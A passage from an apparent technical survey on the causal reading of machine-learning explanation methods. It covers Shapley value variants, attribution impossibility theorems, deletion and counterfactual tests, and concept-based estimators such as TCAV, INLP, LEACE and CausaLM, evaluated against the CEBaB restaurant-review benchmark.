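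LIME's estimand depends on how the user sets the weights. As they concentrate on copies close to the original, LIME's result moves from the Shapley value towards the effect of removing a single feature. Partial dependence varies with the data instead. If *x*<sub>2</sub> were 1 in 90% of the rows, the last line of the table would read 0.9 and 0.1.

### Effects on the model and effects in the world

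Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted attributions that are average causal effects by definition. Their attribution for setting feature *i* to α is

E[*y* | do(*x*<sub>i</sub> = α)] − baseline,

where *y* is the network's output and the baseline is the average of the first term over all the values that the feature can take. They assume that the inputs may share hidden causes but do not cause one another. An intervention on one input then leaves the distribution of the others as it was, and the first term is the same quantity as partial dependence. Instead of running the network on the whole dataset for every value, they approximate it from the means and covariances of the inputs.

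Chattopadhyay and colleagues motivate their method with *f*(*a*, *b*) = *ab* and the baseline (2, 2). Integrated gradients attributes about 3.5 to *a* at the input (3, 5) and about 51 at (3, 100), although *a* has the same value in both. They call this misleading. However, raising *a* from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when *b* is 5 and 100 when *b* is 100, so an attribution that grows with *b* is a mistake only if one wants the average effect of *a*.

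They also trained a recurrent network on sequences where only the first three features determine the class. Across a million test sequences, replacing the first feature with noise changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none. Their method gave the third feature an attribution of zero, while integrated gradients gave it 0.2. But their method gave the second feature a higher attribution than the first (0.72 against 0.48), even though replacing the first changed far more predictions.

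The assumption that inputs do not cause one another fails when a network feeds its own outputs back in as later inputs, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues rerun such networks to see how the later inputs respond. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) drops the assumption and defines total, direct and indirect effects for each input.

All of these effects concern the model's output. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, ask when a partial dependence plot also shows the effect on the real outcome *Y* that the model was trained to predict. They noticed that the plot has the same formula as the back-door adjustment, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for estimating causal effects from observational data:

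E[*Y* | do(*X*<sub>S</sub> = *x*<sub>S</sub>)] = ∫ E[*Y* | *X*<sub>S</sub> = *x*<sub>S</sub>, *X*<sub>C</sub> = *x*<sub>C</sub>] dP(*x*<sub>C</sub>).

Here *X*<sub>S</sub> is the feature of interest and *X*<sub>C</sub> is the set of adjustment variables. If the model closely approximates the expected outcome given the features, and *X*<sub>C</sub> contains all the other features, the right-hand side is the partial dependence function. The equation itself holds if no variable in *X*<sub>C</sub> is an effect of *X*<sub>S</sub> and the variables in *X*<sub>C</sub> together block every back-door path, which roughly means that they account for every confounder.

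Zhao and Hastie illustrate this with house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that air pollution does not cause any of the other recorded features, such as crime or the age of the houses, and that these features account for all the confounding. Partial dependence plots then suggest that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, where prices drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or due to unmeasured confounders.

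Distance from the city's employment centres fails the first condition, because location affects crime and much else. In the raw data, houses further from the centres cost more, but with the other features held fixed, the model predicts higher prices for houses closer to them. Zhao and Hastie take the raw trend as the total effect of distance and the model's curves as its direct effect. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show direct effects. It also defines a plot for total effects, which requires a causal model of how the other features would respond.

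### When the model ignores a feature

Researchers have long disputed whether Shapley values should measure direct or total effects. Implementations usually average over the data instead of using a single baseline, so *v*(*S*) is the expected output when the features in *S* have their actual values and the rest vary. Marginal Shapley values, often called interventional, draw the remaining features from the whole dataset, while conditional Shapley values, also called observational, draw them only from cases that have the same values for the features in *S*.

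*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the difference between the marginal and conditional methods with a model that outputs *x*<sub>1</sub> and ignores *x*<sub>2</sub>. In the data, the two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the input (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above average. The marginal method attributes all 0.5 to *x*<sub>1</sub>. Under the conditional method, learning that *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because *x*<sub>1</sub> must then also be 1. The method therefore attributes 0.25 to each feature, even though changing *x*<sub>2</sub> never changes the output.

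Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal form is the right one. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers fed into the algorithm. Only these numbers cause the output, and an engineer can change one of them without changing the rest, even if the real features affect one another. The original SHAP paper defined Shapley values by the conditional form and used the marginal form as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal form should have been the definition.

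*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) objects that this leaves out everything a feature does through other features. It proposes *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | do(*X*<sub>S</sub> = *x*<sub>S</sub>)], where the intervention takes place in the world, so features downstream of *S* respond. Its test case is also a model that ignores *x*<sub>1</sub>. Suppose the model outputs 2*x*<sub>2</sub>, both features average zero, and *x*<sub>2</sub> is on average half of *x*<sub>1</sub>. At *x*<sub>1</sub> = 4 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 3 the output is 6, and the methods divide it as follows.

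| Method | Share of *x*<sub>1</sub> | Share of *x*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 6 |
| Conditional | 2 | 4 |
| Causal, if *x*<sub>1</sub> causes *x*<sub>2</sub> | 2 | 4 |
| Causal, if *x*<sub>2</sub> causes *x*<sub>1</sub>, or a hidden factor causes both | 0 | 6 |

The conditional method gives the same answer whatever the causal structure, so it credits *x*<sub>1</sub> even when *x*<sub>1</sub> affects nothing. The marginal method never credits *x*<sub>1</sub> because it can only represent direct effects, which Heskes and colleagues find unnatural. If season affects temperature and temperature affects bicycle rentals, the marginal method gives the same explanation for a 13-degree day in autumn and one in winter, although 13 degrees is unusually warm for winter. A variant that counts only orders in which causes come before their effects would credit season with its full indirect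 effect, giving shares of 4 and 2.

The best argument for the conditional form is that the marginal method draws features independently of one another, and so runs the model on combinations that never occur. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested the consequences on synthetic data with 20 features, where outliers differed from normal cases in the first five. Their detector was always right, and they counted an explanation as wrong if those five features did not get the five largest values. A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level, and two thirds were wrong at the highest. The conditional method made far fewer errors.

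Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict from census data whether someone earns over $50,000, then fine-tuned it to depend less on the sex field. The two versions agreed on 98.5% of the data, but the marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero in the second, while the conditional values barely changed. Frye and colleagues regard the zero as a concealed bias. It may well be an accurate estimate of the direct effect, since the second network can infer sex from other fields without using the sex field, but it misleads people who take it to mean that the predictions are unrelated to sex. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a more troubling case, in which researchers took models that relied entirely on a sensitive feature such as race for realistic inputs, and changed their behaviour on unrealistic inputs until the marginal value for that feature vanished.

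Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to their averages one by one. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. This was nearly inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change from setting that feature to its average. Their other experiment used a model to learn about genes. In it, 40 of 1,000 correlated genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40.

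*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as "a source of controversy". But if an explanation is supposed to estimate the effect of an intervention, the conditional form is the hardest to defend. It measures how much a feature's value reveals about the output. This is useful for finding proxies for race or sex, but the measure can be large even when the feature has no effect. The marginal form estimates direct effects on the model's output, but it relies on the model's behaviour on strange inputs. Estimating total effects requires the causal form, which needs a causal graph that someone must justify.

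Correlated features cause a further problem when several models are equally accurate. If two features carry nearly the same information, these models may rely on different ones, so a ranking that is right for one model may be wrong for another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under these conditions no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete (ordering every pair of features) all at once.

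### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Suppose a model *f* has a single feature, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. Completeness then fixes the attribution at *f*(1) − *f*(0). If the output rises steadily from 0 to 1, the attribution is 1. It is also 1 if the output rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1, but in that case a small increase in the feature at the input lowers the output. A user therefore can't tell from the attribution whether raising the feature would increase the output.

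*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) extends this to models with many features. Its theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions, but conditional Shapley values break linearity when features are correlated, as in Janzing and colleagues' example, where an unused feature gets 0.25. The theorems also assume that some of the baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood of the input that the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions that continue any local behaviour outside that neighbourhood. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

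Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, some model in the class has both. Now suppose a user has to decide between two hypotheses about a model, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output", and sees only the attribution. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second hypothesis when it is true, and specificity is the probability of keeping the first when that is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The main theorem is that

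specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

and flipping a coin achieves equality. The same holds for deciding whether the output depends on the feature at all near this input. A positive attribution therefore doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature will increase the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't guarantee that the feature can be ignored.

This is a worst-case result about what can be inferred from the attribution alone. Someone who also knows that the model is linear can get the answer from the attribution. The theorems do not cover gradients, which are not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a test based on the gradient is always right for small enough input changes. The theorems also do not apply to a user who runs the model on changed inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

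A worst case might never occur in practice, so they also looked at averages. For a simple family of one-feature models, *ax*<sup>n</sup> − *x* with *a* drawn from a normal distribution, the attribution had the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of several real datasets and took 20 test examples from each. To get the true answer, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing at choosing which direction to change a feature and at detecting features that matter locally. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

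### Deleting words to test an explanation

For text, varying a feature by 10% makes no sense, so researchers usually test attributions by deletion. They remove the words that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use two common versions, both based on

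*f*(*x*)<sub>ŷ</sub> − *f*(*x* after removal)<sub>ŷ</sub>,

where ŷ is the class that the model originally predicted. For sufficiency, they keep only the top 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words and average the results. A low score is good, since it means that those words alone sustain the prediction. For comprehensiveness, they remove the top words and keep the rest, and a high score is good.

Both scores measure the effect of intervening on a group of words, which avoids some of the problems with single features. For min(1, *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>), removing one feature has no effect and removing two has the full effect. The problem is what to replace the words with. A review with 80% of its words missing is unlike anything in the training data, so critics had argued that a fall in confidence might come from the odd text rather than the lost information.

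Hase and colleagues find this objection incomplete, because for a given trained model the removal certainly caused the fall. They object instead that the size of the fall depends on chance. Suppose someone trains a network to classify the sentiment of single words, then tests an explanation by replacing the word with a mask symbol. The network never saw that symbol in training, so its output for the symbol depends on factors such as the random starting weights. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from the data, but this one partly reflects the random seed.

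Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words by measuring how much accuracy models kept when random words were removed. Accuracy fell least when the words were replaced with mask symbols or the network's attention to them was blocked. Filling the gaps with words that a language model predicts, which sounds more natural, often lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best method did. Changing the training helped more. They added a copy of every training example with most of its words removed at random, so that the models had seen such inputs before. This raised accuracy on reduced inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on ordinary test data by 0.7 points.

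Retraining also changed which explanations looked best. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Anchors had a better sufficiency score than LIME on ordinary models (11.9 against 20.0, where lower is better). On the retrained models, LIME scored 27.1 and Anchors 31.0. In most comparisons, LIME did worse on sufficiency than a baseline that tries random sets of words and keeps the best, though that baseline has an advantage because it optimises the sufficiency score itself.

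Retraining solves the problem only for people who can choose which model to deploy, because the retrained network is a different model and a faithful explanation of it may be wrong about the original.

### Changing words instead of deleting them

*Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) points to another weakness of deletion. Suppose two texts differ only in their last word, "good" in one and "bad" in the other, and the model classifies the first as positive and the second as negative. An explanation that picks out the last word is right for both texts. But deleting that word makes the texts identical, so the model gives them the same class, and one of the two predictions doesn't change. A test that counts changed predictions will mark the explanation as a failure for that text. Swapping "good" and "bad" would have changed both predictions.

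Their test therefore gives the selected features new values and leaves the rest of the input alone. If a model predicts "student" and the explanation is that the person is aged 10–16, the test tries other age groups until the prediction changes. With several selected features, it searches through combinations of values. Validity is the share of inputs for which the prediction changes, and proximity is the average distance between the original and the changed input. The final score is

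validity / proximity,

so an explanation does well if small changes to the features it selects often change the prediction. Suppose one method's features change 80% of predictions at an average distance of 2, and another's change 60% at an average distance of 1. The second method wins, with 0.6 against 0.4. A softer version replaces the count of changed predictions with the average fall in the probability of the original class.

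Ge and colleagues checked the test itself on explanations of logistic regression, a model simple enough that the true importance of each feature is known. Their scores agreed with the truth at least as well as the existing deletion scores did. This is encouraging, but the agreement may not carry over to networks in which features interact, because logistic regression adds up a separate contribution from each feature before converting the sum into a probability.

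The score also has a different estimand from the ICaCE, because it searches for any new value that changes the prediction, whereas the ICaCE fixes the new value in advance. A feature can therefore score well because of one unusual value, even if the changes that a user cares about have no effect. For text, trying every word would take too long, so Ge and colleagues search over the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. They look for a nearby point that lowers the probability of the original class, but the objective doesn't require this point to correspond to an actual word. As a result, the test can run the model on inputs as unfamiliar as those that deletion produces.

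## Concept-based methods read as estimators of concept effects

Feature attribution assigns importance to words, pixels or the columns of a table. Other methods assess concepts instead, but their original outputs have little in common. One returns a percentage of test inputs, another a share of the model's accuracy, and another an edited set of activations. Abraham and colleagues made them comparable by rewriting each as a function of a text and a concept change:

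*M*(*x*, *C*: *c* → *c*′) = predicted change in the class probabilities of *f*.

For the lobster review and the change from bad to good service, a perfect method would return (−0.1, −0.3, 0.4).

Some of the methods work inside the explained model, so we write the model as *f*(*x*) = *N*(φ(*x*)), where the encoder φ turns the text into a list of activations and the head *N* turns the activations into class probabilities. All the methods learn from ordinary reviews rather than pairs of originals and counterfactuals. Each review has concept labels, which record whether the food, service, ambiance and noise were good, bad or not mentioned.

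### Methods that need only the model's outputs

The simplest method is CONEXP, short for conditional expectation, which Goyal and colleagues introduced as a non-causal baseline:

CONEXP(*c* → *c*′) = average of *f*(*x*) over texts with *C* = *c*′ − average of *f*(*x*) over texts with *C* = *c*.

This is the CaCE formula without the do-operator. It is already a difference in probabilities, so it needed no adaptation. It returns the same vector for every review in which the service changes from bad to good.

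S-Learner comes from research on how the effect of a treatment varies between individuals. One first trains a simple model *g*, here a logistic regression, to predict the explained model's output from the concept labels alone. To explain a review, one enters its labels into *g* twice, once with the new value of the concept and once with the old one:

S-Learner(*x*, *c* → *c*′) = *g*(*c*′, other concepts of *x*) − *g*(*c*, other concepts of *x*).

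Abraham and colleagues compare this method to LIME, with concepts in place of words or pixels. Since a new review may have no concept labels, they train separate classifiers to predict the labels from the text.

Approx, short for approximate counterfactuals, is a matching method that they added as a baseline. It takes the predicted labels of the review, changes the label of the concept in question, and picks at random another diner's review with exactly the resulting labels:

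Approx(*x*, *c* → *c*′) = *f*(*x*<sub>match</sub>) − *f*(*x*).

For the lobster review, the match must praise the food, ambiance and service without mentioning noise. Toker and colleagues use a version with three matches instead of one and accept a match with one wrong label when no exact match exists.

Approx and the reference effect both use the model's actual output on the original review, which helps Approx. S-Learner lacks this advantage because both of its terms are regression predictions.

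### A worked example of confounding

Suppose a model adds 1 star for good service and 2 stars for good food, and nothing else affects its output. Half of the reviews describe good service, and in 80% of reviews the food and service are either both good or both bad. The reviews fall into four groups, one for each combination of food and service quality.

| Service | Food | Share of reviews | Stars added |
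|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 40% | 3 |
| Good | Bad | 10% | 1 |
| Bad | Good | 10% | 2 |
| Bad | Bad | 40% | 0 |

Reviews with good service get 2.6 added stars on average, and reviews with bad service get 0.4. CONEXP therefore puts the effect of service at

1 + 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 2.2 stars,

more than twice the true effect of 1. The excess of 1.2 stars belongs to the food. Approx compares reviews with the same food, so it subtracts 2 from 3 or 0 from 1, and gets 1 either way. A linear S-Learner also gets 1, because only the coefficients 1 for service and 2 for food reproduce all four groups.

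The coloured-bar experiments of Goyal and colleagues show the same error in a trained network. When 60% of horizontal bars and 40% of vertical bars were red, the network ignored colour, and the true effect was 0.00, but CONEXP gave 0.21. This is almost exactly the expected difference of 0.20, since 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars were horizontal. When 99% of horizontal bars and 1% of vertical bars were red, the network did use colour, with a true effect of 0.58, but CONEXP gave 1.00.

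S-Learner and Approx also fail if the dataset lacks a label for a confounder. Suppose good value for money adds another star and, regardless of the food, 70% of reviews with good service describe good value, compared with 30% of the others. If nobody labelled value for money, both methods estimate the effect of service as 1.4 stars instead of 1. Goyal and colleagues considered this kind of adjustment unreliable for photographs because nobody can list everything that influences both a concept and an image.

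Wrong labels have a similar effect. If the classifier that predicts the food label is wrong for a random 10% of reviews, some reviews with the same label differ in actual food quality. Among reviews labeled "good food", the food is actually good in 97% of those with good service but only 69% of those with bad service. Both methods then return about 1.56 stars, so these errors bring back almost half of the confounding.

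Both methods fail if food and service always agree, because Approx then finds no match and a regression can divide the 3 stars between the two concepts in any proportion. S-Learner can also fail when concepts interact. Suppose good service adds 2 stars when the food is good and nothing when the food is bad. Matching on food recovers both effects, but a linear regression with one coefficient per concept estimates an effect of 1 star for every review. Logistic regression lets the effect vary somewhat, because its predicted probabilities change less near 0 and 1, but this variation may not match that of the explained model.

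Finally, food may be a mediator. If food and service agree so often only because bad service spoils the food, the total effect of service is 2.2 stars. CONEXP then gets the total effect right, while S-Learner and Approx return the direct effect of 1 star. The table of reviews would be the same whether or not food is a mediator.

### Directions in the activations

TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, was designed to test whether a concept matters to a model's recognition of a whole class, such as whether stripes matter to its recognition of zebras. TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of inputs that contain the concept from those of inputs that don't. The linear classifier's weights form a vector *v*<sub>C</sub>, which points in the direction that makes the concept more likely. For each test input, TCAV then computes how fast the model's score for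 the class rises as the activations move in this direction. The original TCAV score is the share of test inputs for which the class score rises. A TCAV score of 0.9 means that the class score rises for 90% of test inputs, but it doesn't measure by how much.

Abraham and colleagues needed a vector for each review, so they kept the slopes themselves instead of counting the positive ones:

TCAV(*C*; *x*) = (∇*N*<sub>k</sub>(φ(*x*)) · *v*<sub>C</sub>) for each class *k*.

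These are slopes of the scores that the network computes before converting them into probabilities. The adapted TCAV passes each slope through the hyperbolic tangent, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, to put it on a similar scale to probabilities. But this does not turn a slope into a change in probability. If moving along *v*<sub>C</sub> raises the scores of all three classes at a rate of 2, the probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on differences between scores, but the adapted TCAV returns (0.96, 0.96, 0.96). One could instead move the activations a fixed distance along *v*<sub>C</sub>, run the head on the result and subtract the original probabilities from the new ones.

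The choice of training examples for the linear classifier may have done more damage. Abraham and colleagues trained it to separate reviews that mention a concept, favourably or not, from reviews that don't. The vector for food therefore points towards "mentions food" rather than "good food". The adapted method also returns the same vector for a given review whether the intended change makes the food good, bad or unmentioned.

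This predictably causes error when the true effects are opposites. An estimate with a cosine distance of 0.4 from one effect has a distance of 1.6 from the opposite effect, and the two distances always average 1. TCAV's cosine error of about 1 for every model may therefore be due to the missing direction of the change as well as to any weakness of concept vectors. Labels for good and bad food were available, so a vector from "bad" to "good" would have been possible.

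Even such a vector would not control for confounders. If activations encode service noisily, a classifier can predict service better by also using the activations that encode food. *v*<sub>C</sub> then points partly towards food, and the slope along it mixes the effects of service and food. Like other gradients, the slope is also local, and it can be close to zero when the model already gives one answer a probability near 1.

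The original form of ConceptSHAP finds a set of concepts automatically and uses Shapley values to measure how much each contributes to the explained model's accuracy. It requires the set to be nearly complete, meaning that the concepts together preserve most of the model's accuracy above chance. If the model is 70% accurate, guessing is 20% accurate, and the concepts alone allow 66% accuracy, the completeness is (66 − 20)/(70 − 20), or 0.92.

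For restaurant reviews, Abraham and colleagues fixed the concepts in advance and used the TCAV vectors to represent them. For every subset *S* of the four concepts, the method reduces the activations of a review to their components along the vectors in *S*. A small neural network learns to turn these few numbers back into a full set of activations, on which the explained model's head can run. Call the resulting class probabilities η(*S*). The estimate for a concept is the average of

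η(*S* ∪ {*C*}) − η(*S*)

over the subsets without that concept, with the usual Shapley weights. The adaptation consists in letting η return probabilities for one review instead of accuracy over a dataset. The completeness of the four concepts was above 0.9 for all models.

The result tends to have the opposite sign from the effect of changing the concept, because it measures what the output gains when the concept's present value becomes available. In a review that praises the food, making that praise available should raise the probability of five stars, but changing the food to bad, or removing it from the review, should lower that probability. This would fit ConceptSHAP's cosine distances for BERT, which were above 1 and therefore worse than guessing. Reversing the sign of every estimate turns a distance *d* into 2 − *d*, so this change of convention alone could have made the scores better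 than guessing.

### Erasing a concept

Erasure methods remove a concept from the activations and compare the outputs before and after. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to make classifiers fairer by removing attributes such as gender. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the activations, then deletes the component of the activations that this classifier uses. Other directions may still carry the information, so INLP repeats both steps on what remains until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common value. The activations are then called linearly guarded.

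Nonlinear classifiers may still detect a concept after INLP has removed it linearly. After 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words had fallen from 100% to 49%, but a small neural network still achieved 85%. The restaurant models could likewise continue to use a concept after INLP, because Abraham and colleagues gave them nonlinear heads.

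To obtain an effect, they ran ten rounds of INLP on the activations, trained a new head *N*′ on the projected activations, and computed

*N*′(φ<sub>erased</sub>(*x*)) − *N*(φ(*x*)).

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the repeated training with one formula. *LEACE* (2023) proves that activations are linearly guarded exactly when their average is the same for every value of the concept. It then derives the smallest edit that achieves this, measured by the average squared change:

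*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*<sup>+</sup>*PW*(*x* − E[*X*]).

Here *x* stands for the activations and E[*X*] for their average. *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, *P* picks out the part correlated with the concept, and *W*<sup>+</sup> undoes the rescaling. The edit subtracts the correlated part and leaves the rest unchanged. For a concept with two values, it removes a single dimension.

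Smaller edits matter because a drop in performance might come from damage to something other than the concept. In *LEACE*'s comparison on BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions to erase parts of speech and still left some of the information, while LEACE removed 17. INLP harmed the model's word predictions most at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the choice of eraser changes the conclusion about where BERT uses parts of speech. In LLaMA 7B, a larger language model, erasing parts of speech at every layer raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method, SAL. Both methods guard the concept, so much of the larger increase with SAL probably reflects damage to other information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) similarly found that a single projection, based on the difference between group averages, guarded gender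 in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other relations between words less.

### Why clean erasure does not remove confounding

A precise edit can still give a confounded estimate. Suppose the activations of the model in the worked example are just two numbers, one for service and one for food, each 1 for good and 0 for bad. Food predicts service with 80% accuracy. Once INLP has removed the service number, the next classifier will predict service from the food number, so INLP will remove that too.

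LEACE makes a smaller edit but leads to the same estimate. It sets the service number to its average of 0.5, then subtracts the part of the food number that service predicts. For a review with good service, the food number falls by 0.3. The output therefore falls by 0.5 stars from service and 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 stars from food, or 1.1 stars in total. For a review with bad service, the output rises by 1.1 stars. The difference between these two changes is 2.2 stars, the same as the CONEXP estimate.

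This equality holds whenever the output is a linear function of the activations and the head stays unchanged. Linearly guarded activations have the same average for good and bad service, so the average output after erasure is also the same for both groups. Erasure has therefore removed the entire original gap between their average outputs, and CONEXP is defined as this gap. With nonlinear heads the equality is only approximate, but the reason for the bias remains. In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, erasure targets decodability, which is an association, while the desired estimand is the effect of an intervention.

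Feder and colleagues wrote that INLP tends to overestimate effects because it does not account for control concepts. One remedy is to erase only the differences in service that remain among reviews with the same food. In the example, this changes only the service number and recovers the gap of 1 star. One could still predict service from the food number in the edited activations, but an estimate of the effect of service should keep food unchanged.

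In a related refinement for fairness, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each classifier on people from one profession, because gender can be guarded in a dataset as a whole but still be predictable among nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also distinguishes global guarding, which LEACE provides, from guarding within each value of the task label. Controlling for confounding would require forming the groups by the confounder. SPLINCE, a later variant of LEACE that preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label, does not control for confounding because it still guards the concept globally.

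Erasure also cannot set a concept to a chosen value. INLP and LEACE cannot change bad service to good service, so Abraham and colleagues describe INLP as able to estimate only a change to "not mentioned". Even this is an approximation, because LEACE moves the average activations of each group to the overall average, which need not resemble the activations for a text without the concept. Suppose 20% of patients report dizziness, and the activations encode it as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Erasure sets this number to 0.2 for everyone. This moves the value for a patient with dizziness only 80% of the way to 0, and raises the value for a patient without dizziness from 0 to 0.2.

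*MidSteer* (2026) describes an edit that reverses the covariance between the activations and a concept instead of setting it to zero. Such an edit could represent a change from bad to good. But in the worked example, the smallest such edit changes the output by 2.2 stars, so the estimated effect has a direction but is still confounded in the same way.

### Training a model to forget

CausaLM, the method of Feder and colleagues, does control for confounders, at the cost of training another encoder. It starts from a pretrained language model such as BERT and adds a training stage before the model learns its final task. The loss in this stage is

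*L* = *L*<sub>language</sub> + *L*<sub>control</sub> − λ*L*<sub>concept</sub>.

The first term covers BERT's original training tasks, such as predicting masked words. The second is the error in predicting a control concept, which the encoder should retain. The third is the error in predicting the concept under study. It has a minus sign, so the encoder is trained to increase this error, while the classifier that predicts the concept is trained to reduce it. The weight λ sets how much removing the concept counts. Feder and colleagues choose the control concepts from a causal graph, so they have to know or assume which concepts are confounders.

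They then train a classifier on the new encoder and compare its outputs with those of the original model. Their original estimate adds up the absolute changes in the class probabilities and averages over texts. If forgetting a concept moves the output from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the result for that text is 0.6. This shows how much the concept matters, but not in which direction. Abraham and colleagues therefore kept the signed difference for each text,

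*N*′(φ<sub>forget</sub>(*x*)) − *N*(φ(*x*)),

and controlled for the concept most correlated with the one under study.

Training a new classifier changes the estimand. In the worked example, suppose CausaLM perfectly removes information about service from the encoder while keeping information about food, and the ratings in the training data follow the same rule as the original model. The best prediction from food alone is then 2.8 added stars when the food is good and 0.2 when it is bad. The output falls from 3 to 2.8 for a review with good food and good service, and from 1 to 0.2 for one with bad food and good service. If the original model treated unmentioned service as halfway between good and bad, both outputs should have fallen by 0.5. Averaged over all reviews, the gap between good and bad service shrinks by 0.64 stars instead of 1, because the new classifier uses food as a partial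 substitute for service.

The difference *N*′ − *N* thus shows how a model trained without the concept would behave. This helps someone decide whether to remove gender from a hiring model, but it is not the effect of gender on the model already in use. Ravfogel and colleagues also retrained the last layer after INLP, which made sense because they wanted a fair and accurate new classifier.

An experiment in *LEACE* shows that retraining can matter in practice. A classifier predicted people's professions from short biographies, and its rate of correct predictions differed between women and men by 0.198 on a measure that combines all professions. Erasing gender reduced this gap to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised it to 0.158.

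### Whether the adaptations are fair

The table shows what each method requires and what its users changed to obtain an effect. Every method also needs concept labels for the data it learns from.

| Method | Access to the explained model | Uses the direction of the change | Controls for other concepts | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONEXP | Outputs | Yes | No | None |
| S-Learner | Outputs | Yes | Yes, if labelled | Predicts missing labels |
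| Approx | Outputs | Yes | Yes, if labelled | None; built as a baseline |
| TCAV | Weights | No | No | Slope passed through tanh, not a count |
| ConceptSHAP | Weights | No | No | Probabilities, not accuracy; TCAV vectors |
| INLP | Weights; new head | No | No | Output after erasure minus output before |
| LEACE | Weights | No | No | Output after erasure minus output before |
| CausaLM | Retraining | No | Chosen concepts | Signed change per text, not average size |

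Abraham and colleagues list Approx as having no control for confounders. That seems too harsh, since Approx matches on every other labelled concept, and exact matching is a standard way to control for confounding. But it depends on predicted labels and ignores anything in the text that the four labels leave out.

The comparison gives some methods more information than others. S-Learner and Approx receive the direction of the change and predictions of all the review's labels. CONEXP receives only the direction, and the methods that work inside the model receive neither. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that INLP might do much better if it were extended to use the missing information. In their dataset, 39% of the text pairs differ by a change from good to bad or from bad to good. An erasure method cannot express either change, so it would score poorly on these pairs even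 if the erasure were perfect.

There is still a case for including such methods, because people use TCAV and erasure to support claims about how much a concept matters to a model. A restaurant owner who asks about better service gains little from a method that can only remove service from the review. The scores are informative about whether these methods, with modest changes, can answer such questions, but they are weaker evidence of how well the methods do what they were designed to do. TCAV might correctly identify which classes are sensitive to a concept even if its slopes are useless as estimates of changes in probability, and INLP might make a classifier fairer even if it overstates the effect of gender.

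A fairer comparison would score erasure only on changes to "not mentioned", and give TCAV a vector from bad to good. Averaging S-Learner's estimates over the possible changes would also show how much of its advantage comes from knowing the direction of change. Toker and colleagues made their comparison partly fairer by testing LEACE only on their medical dataset, where a symptom can be absent, and not on concepts such as gender, where erasure has no clear counterpart in the world. They also combined TCAV's vectors with ConceptSHAP and scored the result only on how it ranks concepts over the whole dataset, which requires neither a direction of change nor a common scale.

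## Human-edited test sets: how CEBaB was built and what it found

Scoring any of these methods requires pairs of texts that differ in one concept and little else. Abraham and colleagues paid people to write them for CEBaB, short for Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark.

### From 2,299 reviews to 15,089 texts

CEBaB started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers edited each review one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise). Each edit had to make the review positive about that aspect, make it negative, or hide the writer's opinion of it, while keeping everything else constant. The workers produced 12,790 edited texts, an average of between five and six per original. At $0.25 per edit, this would have cost about $3,200.

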